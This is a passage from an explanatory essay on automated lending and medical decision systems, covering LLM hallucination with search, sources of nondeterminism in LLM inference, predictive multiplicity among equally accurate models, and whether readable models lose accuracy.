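| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
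| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot with research and medicine. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, since the small increases in both could be due to chance. The rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and required a source for every claim. The judge is also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

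Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source didn't support only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims remained partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

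This changes how a reviewer has to check the letter. A search of a legal database shows when a cited decision doesn't exist, as it did in Mata v. Avianca. If the decision is real but the court never held what the letter claims, the reviewer has to read the decision to find the error.

In long conversations, models can also repeat their earlier mistakes, because each new answer draws on the previous ones. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming conversations, however, hallucinations became rarer in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower.

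A model also has to detect when it needs to search. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about made-up artworks and papers, but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. They suggest that a model has usually learned a little about an obscure item, enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

Language models hallucinate more when a question assumes that something exists. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked six small open models about more than 60,000 terms and names that don't exist. The models treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A lawyer who asks an LLM to summarise Harlow v. Northgate is likewise implying that the case exists.

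Web searches can also return bad material. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which searches give conflicting or unhelpful results, and models such as GPT-4.1 got almost none of the hardest ones right. If a search doesn't settle a question, a model that has learned to guess may still guess. Its answer may include a list of links, which makes it look better supported than an answer from memory.

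## Does the same input always give the same output?

Suppose the lender sends one application to its LLM three times and gets three letters:

- "We refuse your application because your debt is 40% of your income."
- "We can't offer you a loan, since you owe 40% of what you earn."
- "We refuse your application because you have missed a payment."

All three letters give the same decision. The two about debt also mean the same thing, but the one about the missed payment gives a different reason. No two letters are identical byte for byte (in every stored character).

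The applicant cares most that the decision stays the same. Whoever handles an appeal also needs the reason to stay the same, and an auditor who compares stored files automatically needs identical bytes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "bitwise determinism" from "semantic stability", where the wording may vary but the meaning doesn't.

Whether a system is deterministic also depends on what counts as its configuration. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, defines configuration as everything, apart from the inputs, that can change an output. This often includes more than people expect, even for a program made of three rules.

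### Rules

A rules-based program contains no random step unless someone adds one, but it gives the same output for the same input only if the order of the rules, their version, the clock reading and the data it looks up also stay the same. The order in which rules fire can decide whether an existing customer gets a loan, as the CLIPS example showed.

The same form can get a different result on a different day if the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past 12 months. The lender would refuse an applicant on 9 March 2027 who missed a payment on 10 March 2026, but could approve the same form two days later. To avoid confusion, the lender can record the decision date as an input, so that a later rerun uses the original date.

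Stored data can change in ways that are hard to see. Suzuki added a document to an index in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, and then deleted it. The ranking of keyword search results changed, although the visible documents were the same as before, because the index still held the deleted document internally. If a rule used the top search result, its decision could change too.

### Trained models and retraining

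The lender's logistic regression gives our applicant a score of −0.6 every time. A neural network with fixed weights and no random step also gives the same score every time, at least on the same hardware and software. On different hardware or software, the last few decimal places may differ, which matters only for someone almost exactly on the cut-off.

A logistic regression normally has one best set of weights for a given dataset, so retraining it on the same data gives practically the same model. A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the training examples in a random order, so a second training run on the same data produces different weights.

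According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), rebuilding a network exactly requires the same training code, data, settings, sequence of random numbers, software versions and hardware. With all of these fixed, training can be repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across different types of processor. Most organisations don't attempt an exact rebuild, and they usually retrain because they have new data anyway. The new model may be as accurate as the old one but decide some people's cases differently.

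### Equally accurate models that disagree

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They give a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts, adapted here to loans. Four linear models predict who will default:

| Fact A | Fact B | People | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
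| No | No | 25 | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay | Default |
| No | Yes | 25 | Defaulted | Default | Default | Repay | Default |
| Yes | No | 25 | Defaulted | Default | Repay | Default | Default |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | Repaid | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

Each model is wrong about 25 of the 100 people, and no linear model can do better. But any two of these models disagree about 50 people, and every person's prediction depends on which model the lender picked.

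Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change, which is 100% here. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that a switch to any single competing model would change, here 50%. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

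$$\text{discrepancy} \leq R + (R + \epsilon) = 2R + \epsilon$$

R is the best model's error rate, and ε is how much higher a competitor's error rate may be. In the table, 25% plus 25% gives 50%, the highest possible value. If the best model were wrong 3% of the time and the lender accepted competitors up to 1 percentage point worse, a switch could change at most 7% of predictions.

Predicting whether someone will commit another crime is much harder. Marx and colleagues tested linear models on eight US datasets of this kind, and even the best models were wrong about a third of the time. They counted every model whose error rate was within 1 percentage point of the best model's as a competitor. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions. Some of the data came from a well-known investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. When the models predicted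 rearrests in that data, 44% of people received conflicting predictions, and switching from the best model to a single competitor could change up to 17% of predictions. When they predicted violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people received conflicting predictions.

These are worst cases, because the researchers used an optimiser to search for models that disagreed. When they trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, ambiguity in the rearrest data was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A lender that retrains its model would probably see figures closer to these lower ones.

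The results were also less alarming for a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements for it, all simple scoring models with similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but they disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off.

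For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo suggest using whichever model gives the person the lowest risk. On the 2019 data, this policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0% for a single scoring model. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0% for the single model. Choosing such a rule means deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from the data.

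Deep networks can disagree even when they differ only in their random starting weights. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five types of medical image. Within each set of 50, the copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Almost none differed significantly in accuracy, but the share of images on which at least two copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random starting weights.

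The copies also agreed on some wrong diagnoses. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) warns about using agreement between models to decide which cases a person should review, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

Counting yes-or-no disagreements can understate the problem. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Under our lender's 30% cut-off, the first model would approve that person's loan and the second would refuse it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant refused by one model when an equally good model would have approved the loan may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair.

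### Why an LLM varies when its weights don't

An LLM with fixed weights can give different outputs for the same input, mainly because it draws each token at random. The lender could make the draws repeatable by reusing the same seed, the starting value from which computers usually generate random numbers. It could also avoid the draw by setting the temperature to zero.

In theory, either method should make the output repeat exactly. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits:

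$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

An LLM adds up long lists of numbers for every token, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that calculate at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that repeating the same large multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against a common theory that outputs vary mainly because the order of additions depends on which core happens to finish first.

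Outputs vary mainly because the number of requests from other customers varies. A server saves time by processing many people's requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself, but in a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one list among several cores and combine their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same results, but the lender can't see the other customers' requests, so the answers seem to vary at random.

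Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "refused" has a probability of 50.01% and "approved" has 49.99%, a rounding difference can reverse their order even at a temperature of zero, and that can change the rest of the letter.

Rounding also affects answers at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) measured token probabilities in four small models as the batch around a question changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The effect was similar in size across all the models and chips they tested. A short answer with an obvious wording is therefore more likely to come out the same each time than a long letter with many possible phrasings.

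### Making the arithmetic repeat

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was not a factual contradiction.

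The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Making the output deterministic slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

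Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, describes an alternative. The model first generates a stretch of text the fast way. A checker then runs the same model over that stretch in batches of a fixed size, so it always does its additions in the same order. If the two versions first differ at token 20, the program keeps the first 19 tokens, uses the checker's token 20, discards the rest and continues from there. The customer sees only text that has passed the check.

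They compared the speeds when 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer:

| Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Normal software, no guarantee | 931 |
| Batch-invariant kernels for all 11 requests | 415 |
| LLM-42 for the one request | 911 |

LLM-42's speed advantage shrinks as more requests need repeatable output. When all requests needed it, LLM-42 was still faster than the batch-invariant software in seven of eight tests and 6% slower in the other. For services where everyone needs repeatable answers, *CoRun* (2026) keeps the normal kernels but pads the batches to fixed sizes. It reports processing 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant software in the same time.

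A "deterministic" setting may not cover everything the server does. For example, servers also cut long prompts into chunks and reuse work from earlier prompts that began the same way. *Vosti* (2026) varied steps like these in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running LLMs. The token scores changed in both, even with vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode switched on.

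### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki tested commercial LLMs as ordinary customers get them, using US Food and Drug Administration documents about blood glucose meters. For each prompt, the model had to judge whether the documents for one device met a requirement and reply with a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and quoted evidence.

The study covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, making 14 deployments. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two consecutive days in October 2026. Suzuki asked for a temperature of zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

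None of the 14 gave identical output every time. Ten changed at least one label within a single day, and two more did so only between the two days. The table counts the prompts, out of 70, on which at least one of the five runs on the first day differed:

| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
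| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The cited passages changed on more prompts than the labels did in 12 of the 14 deployments, and in the other two neither changed. Comparing only the labels would therefore miss much of the variation in the evidence. One requirement was that a study should use at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, citing a study of precision, and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing a different study in the same document. In the other three runs it answered "Cannot determine".

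Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied much more through one service than through the other, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the system tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each input the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels changed overnight, which a single-day test would have missed. Output may vary even when the deployment doesn't change, because five identical runs are weak evidence of stability, for the reasons given earlier about tests with no errors.

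Long reasoning and long prompts did not fully explain the variation either. When Suzuki reduced the models' reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, labels changed on more prompts in seven. Much shorter prompts eliminated same-day variation in only three of the 14 deployments.

The study doesn't show how much of the variation came from rounding, because only Claude Haiku 4.5, on its two services, ran at a temperature of zero. Eight deployments rejected that setting and used their normal random sampling, and the four Google deployments ignored it.

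Suzuki also built a system that repeats every step exactly. It extracts text from the documents, finds relevant passages, has an open model (Gemma 4 31B) assess them and checks that the quotations are real. It ran on one GPU with batch-invariant kernels. Suzuki repeated 776 assessments after interrupting the process, changing the order of the documents, running up to 16 assessments at once, waiting until another day and moving to another machine with the same type of GPU. All intermediate results and outputs were byte-for-byte identical.

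In a separate test with the 70 prompts and eight requests at a time, switching off batch invariance changed the output on 58 prompts and the label on five. Leaving it on made the run take 18% longer.

The guarantee did not hold across different types of GPU: switching type changed 34 of the 776 labels. Cutting long prompts into smaller chunks changed a few more when several assessments ran at once, which fits what *Vosti* found. The recorded configuration should therefore include the GPU type and how prompts are chunked.

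The study did not measure whether the assessments were correct. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the company that sells the repeatable system, and has applied for a patent on it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. These are reasons for caution about the comparison with commercial services, although anyone with access to those services can repeat the tests of them by sending the same request several times.

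### Settings that customers can no longer choose

Advice to set the temperature to zero is becoming outdated. Google tells developers that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature and two related settings, and that future models will return an error if a request includes them. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the default temperature as 1.0. In Suzuki's tests, both OpenAI models and two of the three Claude models rejected the temperature setting.

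Google recommends writing explicit rules into the model's instructions to make its answers more consistent. These rules can help by making one answer much more likely. If clearer instructions raised the probability of "refused" from the 67% in the first loan example to 95%, about one reply in 20 would still say something else.

Losing the setting doesn't necessarily make a model less consistent. The Gemini models were among the most consistent that Suzuki tested, even though the setting had no effect on them. But the lender can no longer control the variation directly, so it has to measure it. A lender that needs a guarantee of consistency would have to run an open model itself or find a provider that offers that guarantee.

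### What repeatable output is good for

Suppose our applicant appeals six months after the refusal. If the lender has kept the application and the full configuration, it can run the system again. An identical letter confirms that this configuration produces that letter from that application. If the letter differs, something in the record is missing or wrong. A stored copy of the original letter shows what the applicant received, but not whether the system would still produce it.

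Repeatable output also makes changes easier to check. Suppose the lender edits its prompt, reruns 1,000 old applications and finds that 60 decisions have changed. With a deterministic system, the edit caused all 60, and staff can read each one. If 50 decisions would have changed in any rerun even without the edit, the lender would need many repeated runs to estimate the edit's effect, and it still couldn't be sure which applicants the edit had affected. Repeatable output helps engineers find bugs too, because they can make the same failure happen again.

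The lender still needs to keep its old outputs. Suzuki notes that the EU requires medical device manufacturers to keep technical records for at least ten years, which is far longer than providers usually offer a particular model and may be longer than a type of GPU is available.

A system that always gives the same output for the same input can still be wrong. Robodebt's averaging gave the same false debt every time anyone ran it. Changing the wording can also change the output. A perfectly deterministic LLM could refuse an applicant who writes "I earn 30,000 a year" and approve one who writes "my annual income is 30,000", because these are different inputs. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seemed completely reliable on a standard prompt often failed on reworded or reordered versions of it.

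They also argue that forcing a model to give one answer hides its uncertainty. If "refused" has a probability of 67% and "approved" has 24%, a model at a temperature of zero refuses every time, as it would if "refused" had 99%, so the lender can't tell a close case from a clear one. For the same reason, a dangerous reply that appears once in 1,000 random draws may never appear in a test at a temperature of zero.

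This is a good argument against judging a model by a single answer, but not against repeatable arithmetic. With batch-invariant kernels and recorded seeds, the lender could draw 100 replies to the same application and might find that 26 of them approve the loan. An auditor could repeat the draws and get the same 26 approvals. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty, not numerical noise, and repeatable arithmetic removes that noise.

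Their point about security is harder to answer. If the system always gives the same output for the same text, an applicant who finds a sentence that gets a bad loan approved can share it, and it will work every time in the same application. The lender's engineers can at least reproduce the approval while they look for a fix.

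## Does a more explainable system make more errors?

A lender that wants decisions it can trace might expect them to be less accurate. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s accepted this trade-off when they used logistic regression on patients instead of neural networks, their most accurate models. A 2016 call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart on which the more accurate methods were harder to explain.

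Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She calls it a myth that there *must* be a trade-off. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for debt and income. For high-stakes decisions, she wants organisations to use models that people can understand, instead of adding post-hoc explanations to models they can't. She argues that an explanation that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere.

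### Why readable models can be just as accurate

Readable models are a subset of all possible models. If G is the set of readable models and F is the set of all models, then

$$\min_{f \in F} \text{err}(f) \;\leq\; \min_{g \in G} \text{err}(g)$$

The best model of any kind is therefore at least as accurate as the best readable one. This looks like a proof of the trade-off, but the lender doesn't get the best model. It gets the one that training picks from a limited number of past loans, and a larger set of models offers more ways to fit patterns that arose by chance. With fictional error rates:

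| Models allowed | Best possible | Picked using 1,000 loans | Picked using a million loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable only | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Any kind | 11% | 14% | 11% |

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows theoretically how each possible relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise. According to the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), complex models can be more accurate when the true pattern is complex and the data are varied and plentiful.

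The previous section discussed the existence of many equally accurate models as a problem for applicants. Rudin also argues that if a dataset allows a large and varied set of such models, at least one is probably readable. She offers this as a likely explanation but does not guarantee that it holds for any particular dataset.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds that noise enlarges the set of models that are about equally accurate. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 25 of them default. Every model has to treat all 100 alike, so even the most complex one will be wrong about at least 25. Noise also makes overfitting more likely, which gives the analyst another reason to choose a simpler model. Lending, bail and much of medicine are noisy like this.

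### Loan defaults and rearrests

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One of the prizes went to an additive model that needed no separate explanation. Rudin and her co-authors later compared seven methods on the competition's data, which have 23 facts about each applicant. These are five of them:

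| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Out of 1,000 applications, the additive model would misjudge about 262 and the neural network about 278. Accuracy varied by about two points between the ten test sets, so the order of the top four may be due to chance. A single decision tree with seven leaves was also about 72% accurate.

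The additive model came from Rudin's own group, which had an incentive to tune it well. The data also seem to cover unusually difficult applicants, and every method got fewer than three quarters of them right. Simple models should do well on such noisy problems, so the result doesn't show that they would do as well on cleaner ones.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for:

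- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training mistakes}}{\text{training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The person who sets λ therefore decides how much training accuracy to give up for a shorter list. The shorter list may be just as accurate on new cases, since a rule that helps so little may only fit chance patterns in the training data.

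COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks because the comparison doesn't test a complex learned model. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows only that a long, secret questionnaire was no more accurate than three public rules.

The length of the questionnaire can itself cause errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

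$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

A tool that needs only age, sex and criminal record leaves far fewer chances for errors in the input data. An accuracy test on clean data would not show this advantage.

### Comparisons across many datasets

One or two datasets can't settle whether more explainable systems make more errors. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, notes that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose methods, which leaves little guidance on how readable methods compare.

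*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two studies. In one, on 16 classification tasks from drug research, opaque combinations of decision trees were slightly more accurate than readable models. The other, on public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain, which is a fair objection to Rudin's argument. For example, the additive model of hospital readmissions described earlier was readable in principle but had more than 4,000 terms.

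*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. The papers concluded in favour of the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%. They found the two equal on 9% and gave no clear verdict on the rest. The review's own analysis of the scores found neither kind consistently better, though networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more columns.

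Most of the datasets and networks were small. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven input columns, and 70% of the networks had only one middle layer, among papers that gave the number. The review is good evidence for a hospital with 1,400 patient records, but it shows little about how well a modern network could perform with a million records.

TabArena, a public benchmark, gives a more current picture. Its founders picked 51 datasets out of 1,053 candidates, as *TabArena* (2025) describes, and anyone can submit new methods. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of October 2026, which had 99 entries. The table gives the average gap between each method's error and the lowest error that any method achieved on the same dataset:

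| Method | All 51 datasets | Predicting a category (38) | Predicting a number (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 35% | 33% | 39% |
| Additive model (EBM) | 21% | 23% | 17% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 18% | 20% | 11% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 17% | 19% | 10% |
| Neural network (RealMLP) | 16% | 19% | 8% |
| Tabular foundation model (LimiX-2) | 3% | 4% | 1% |

These gaps are relative, so they look larger than the differences a user would notice. A model with an AUC of 0.90 is 0.10 short of perfect, so a 20% gap means the best method scored 0.02 higher, at 0.92.

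The linear model did much worse than the rest, but the additive model, which people can also read, closed most of the gap with boosted trees. When predicting categories, such as "default" or "repay", it was only two to four points behind them. A lender whose logistic regression is inaccurate should therefore try an additive model before switching to a model that people can't read.

The bottom row is harder for Rudin's side to answer. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance on a very large number of tables. It isn't an LLM, because it works on tables instead of text. The lender gives it the past loans with their outcomes and the new application, and it returns a prediction without further training. Each prediction can draw on all the past loans at once, so there is no short list of weights or curves to read.

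The developers of such a model wrote *TabAbax*, but their own model ranked only eleventh, so the results don't favor it. Some of these models may have been trained on the benchmark's public datasets, which would inflate their scores. Even so, the gap is much larger than the earlier one between additive models and boosted trees, so choosing a readable model now probably means losing some accuracy on many tables where the loss used to be small.

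### Text and images

Suppose a hospital wants to label its radiology reports by whether they describe pneumonia. A program that looks for the word "pneumonia" will wrongly label "no evidence of pneumonia" as a case. Someone can add a rule for "no evidence of", but "pneumonia cannot be excluded" needs another, and the program will miss "consolidation, probably infectious" because it doesn't contain the word. An LLM can usually handle such variety because its training text contains many ways of saying the same thing.

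The two systems also make different kinds of mistake. The program will make the same mistake on every report that contains a particular unforeseen phrase, so one edit can correct all of them. An LLM's mistakes are harder to group and may not repeat. Most of the commercial models Suzuki tested on device documents changed some of their labels between runs. If the reports come from a template with a fixed list of findings, the program may well make fewer errors than the LLM.

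People can also turn text into meaningful columns and then use a readable model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, inspection records and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved much more when the team read the results, found faults in the data and processed the data again. The most accurate models the team found were short and readable.

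This approach fails for images because pixels, unlike the columns of a table, have no fixed meaning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly says that decision trees can't outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in image analysis.

Her answer is to make the network itself easier to understand. Her group's prototype networks learn typical parts of each kind of object, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. To identify the species in a new photograph, the network scores how closely parts of the picture match these prototypes and adds up the weighted scores. The scores therefore show how the network made its choice, rather than being an explanation produced afterwards. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are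 based on, though harder to train.

A birdwatcher can follow only part of that explanation, because the network has also learned what counts as a close match, in layers that nobody can read. If it matched two X-rays because both came from the same scanner, a doctor would see two similar patches of lung and might assume that the network had matched them because of the disease.

### Are the best abilities of LLMs beyond any readable rules?

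Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the trade-off is unavoidable for LLMs. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain an LLM. A set of readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
2. Any set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program like MYCIN that applies experts' knowledge as rules.
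3. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than LLMs.
4. The rules therefore can't cover everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that whatever LLMs can do beyond expert systems is exactly what readable rules can't capture.

The argument uses "expert system" to mean any readable set of rules, including those no one has written yet, but also to mean only the rule sets in the historical record, which people wrote mostly by interviewing experts in the 1970s and 1980s. Those programs failed partly because experts couldn't state everything they knew, as Cheng says, but the rearrest rules came from data, so no expert had to state them. The failures of earlier rule sets are some evidence about future ones, but they can't prove that none will succeed.

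Cheng separately argues that the obstacle is one of principle, because separate IF-THEN rules can't express quantities that continuously depend on one another. The example is an ancient Chinese story about a cook, Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill. Ding's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he used a moment before.

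But a rule can contain a formula. The lender's rule, for example, divides debt by income. An LLM's program and weights are already a complete set of exact rules, because the computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. Nobody can understand billions of weights by reading them, but that is because of their size and complexity, not because rules are discrete and the quantities are continuous. Cheng even grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the cook's skill.

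Size is a serious obstacle, and Cheng makes a better argument from it by citing a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This makes a short and complete account of an LLM very unlikely. But a lender only needs good rules for deciding on loans, and those could exist even if no readable rules could reproduce everything the LLM does.

A model's valuable abilities aren't necessarily the ones we can't explain. For example, researchers have partly traced how a model adds two numbers, and that ability is just as useful as before.

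Baker ran a small test of whether readable rules have reached their limit. One LLM writes rules in plain English from a few examples, and a cheaper LLM applies them to each case. The first LLM then revises the rules using some of the mistakes, and the process repeats until the score stops improving. The final answer comes from a vote among three sets of rules. To stop the models from relying on prior knowledge, Baker disguised well-known datasets, for example by presenting Titanic passengers as medical patients.

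He reports that these rules beat conventional readable models on five of six datasets. The exception was a set of 1,000 German loans, where the rules did slightly worse than always predicting the most common outcome. Some of his figures conflict, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The experiments also used small tables of data, which don't test the open-ended abilities Cheng has in mind. Still, the results suggest that people in the 1980s had not found the best readable rules, even for simple problems.

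### Choosing a system for a particular task

If the task is to apply the lender's 35% debt limit, the more explainable system is at least as accurate, because a learned model can at best match a correct rules-based program. The same is true of any task that a law or policy defines exactly, as long as the facts are in a form the program can use. When the policy changes, someone can update the program by editing a number, whereas a learned model needs new examples.

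Predicting who will default is different because no policy defines the answer, and the patterns that predict default can change. TabArena's test cases resemble its training cases, so its scores don't show how accurately a method would predict defaults in a recession. A readable model won't necessarily be more accurate then, but staff can see how heavily it relies on missed payments and ask whether that still makes sense.

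The cost of mistakes determines how much a small gain in accuracy is worth. The lender's statistical model missed 40 defaults and refused 90 good customers per 1,000 loans, which cost 550,000. Suppose an unreadable model would miss 37 and refuse 84:

$$37 \times 7{,}000 + 84 \times 3{,}000 = 511{,}000$$

It saves 39,000, but six extra missed defaults from a hidden fault would cost 42,000 and cancel the saving. If the lender could have found that fault by reading the simpler model, the simpler model would have been cheaper. In interpreting medical scans, a network's advantage over any readable model may be so large that no plausible fault would cancel it. The hospital then has to test the network for faults, since it can't find them by reading it.

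The lender can't tell in advance whether neural networks or trees will do better on its data, so it has to build both and compare them on its own past loans. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, searched hundreds of measurable traits of the TabArena datasets, such as size and the share of missing values. None reliably predicted which kind of model would do better, although 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern.

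Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task, which would require it to try them. She also suggests a stricter rule that would ban the black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The first proposal is easier to defend, because "equally well" depends on the margin of error and on which mistakes the organisation considers serious.

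## How can people check each system, and can one system check another?

The lender can check its system before use, when it makes each decision, and afterwards. What a reviewer can usefully inspect depends on the kind of system:

| System | Before use | At the decision | Afterwards | What may get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-based system | Every rule, and a table of their combinations | The facts and the rules that fired | How often each rule fires | A consistent rule that is wrong |
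| Statistical model | Weights or curves, and error rates on past cases | What each input contributed | Defaults among approved applicants | Good customers it refused, who never get the chance to repay |
| Deep neural network | Error rates on cases from several places | The scan itself, and the score | Later test results | A shortcut that also works on the test cases |
| LLM | Error rates for one prompt and version | The figures and sources in the text | The logged prompt, rerun with one fact changed | A sensible reason that didn't drive the decision |

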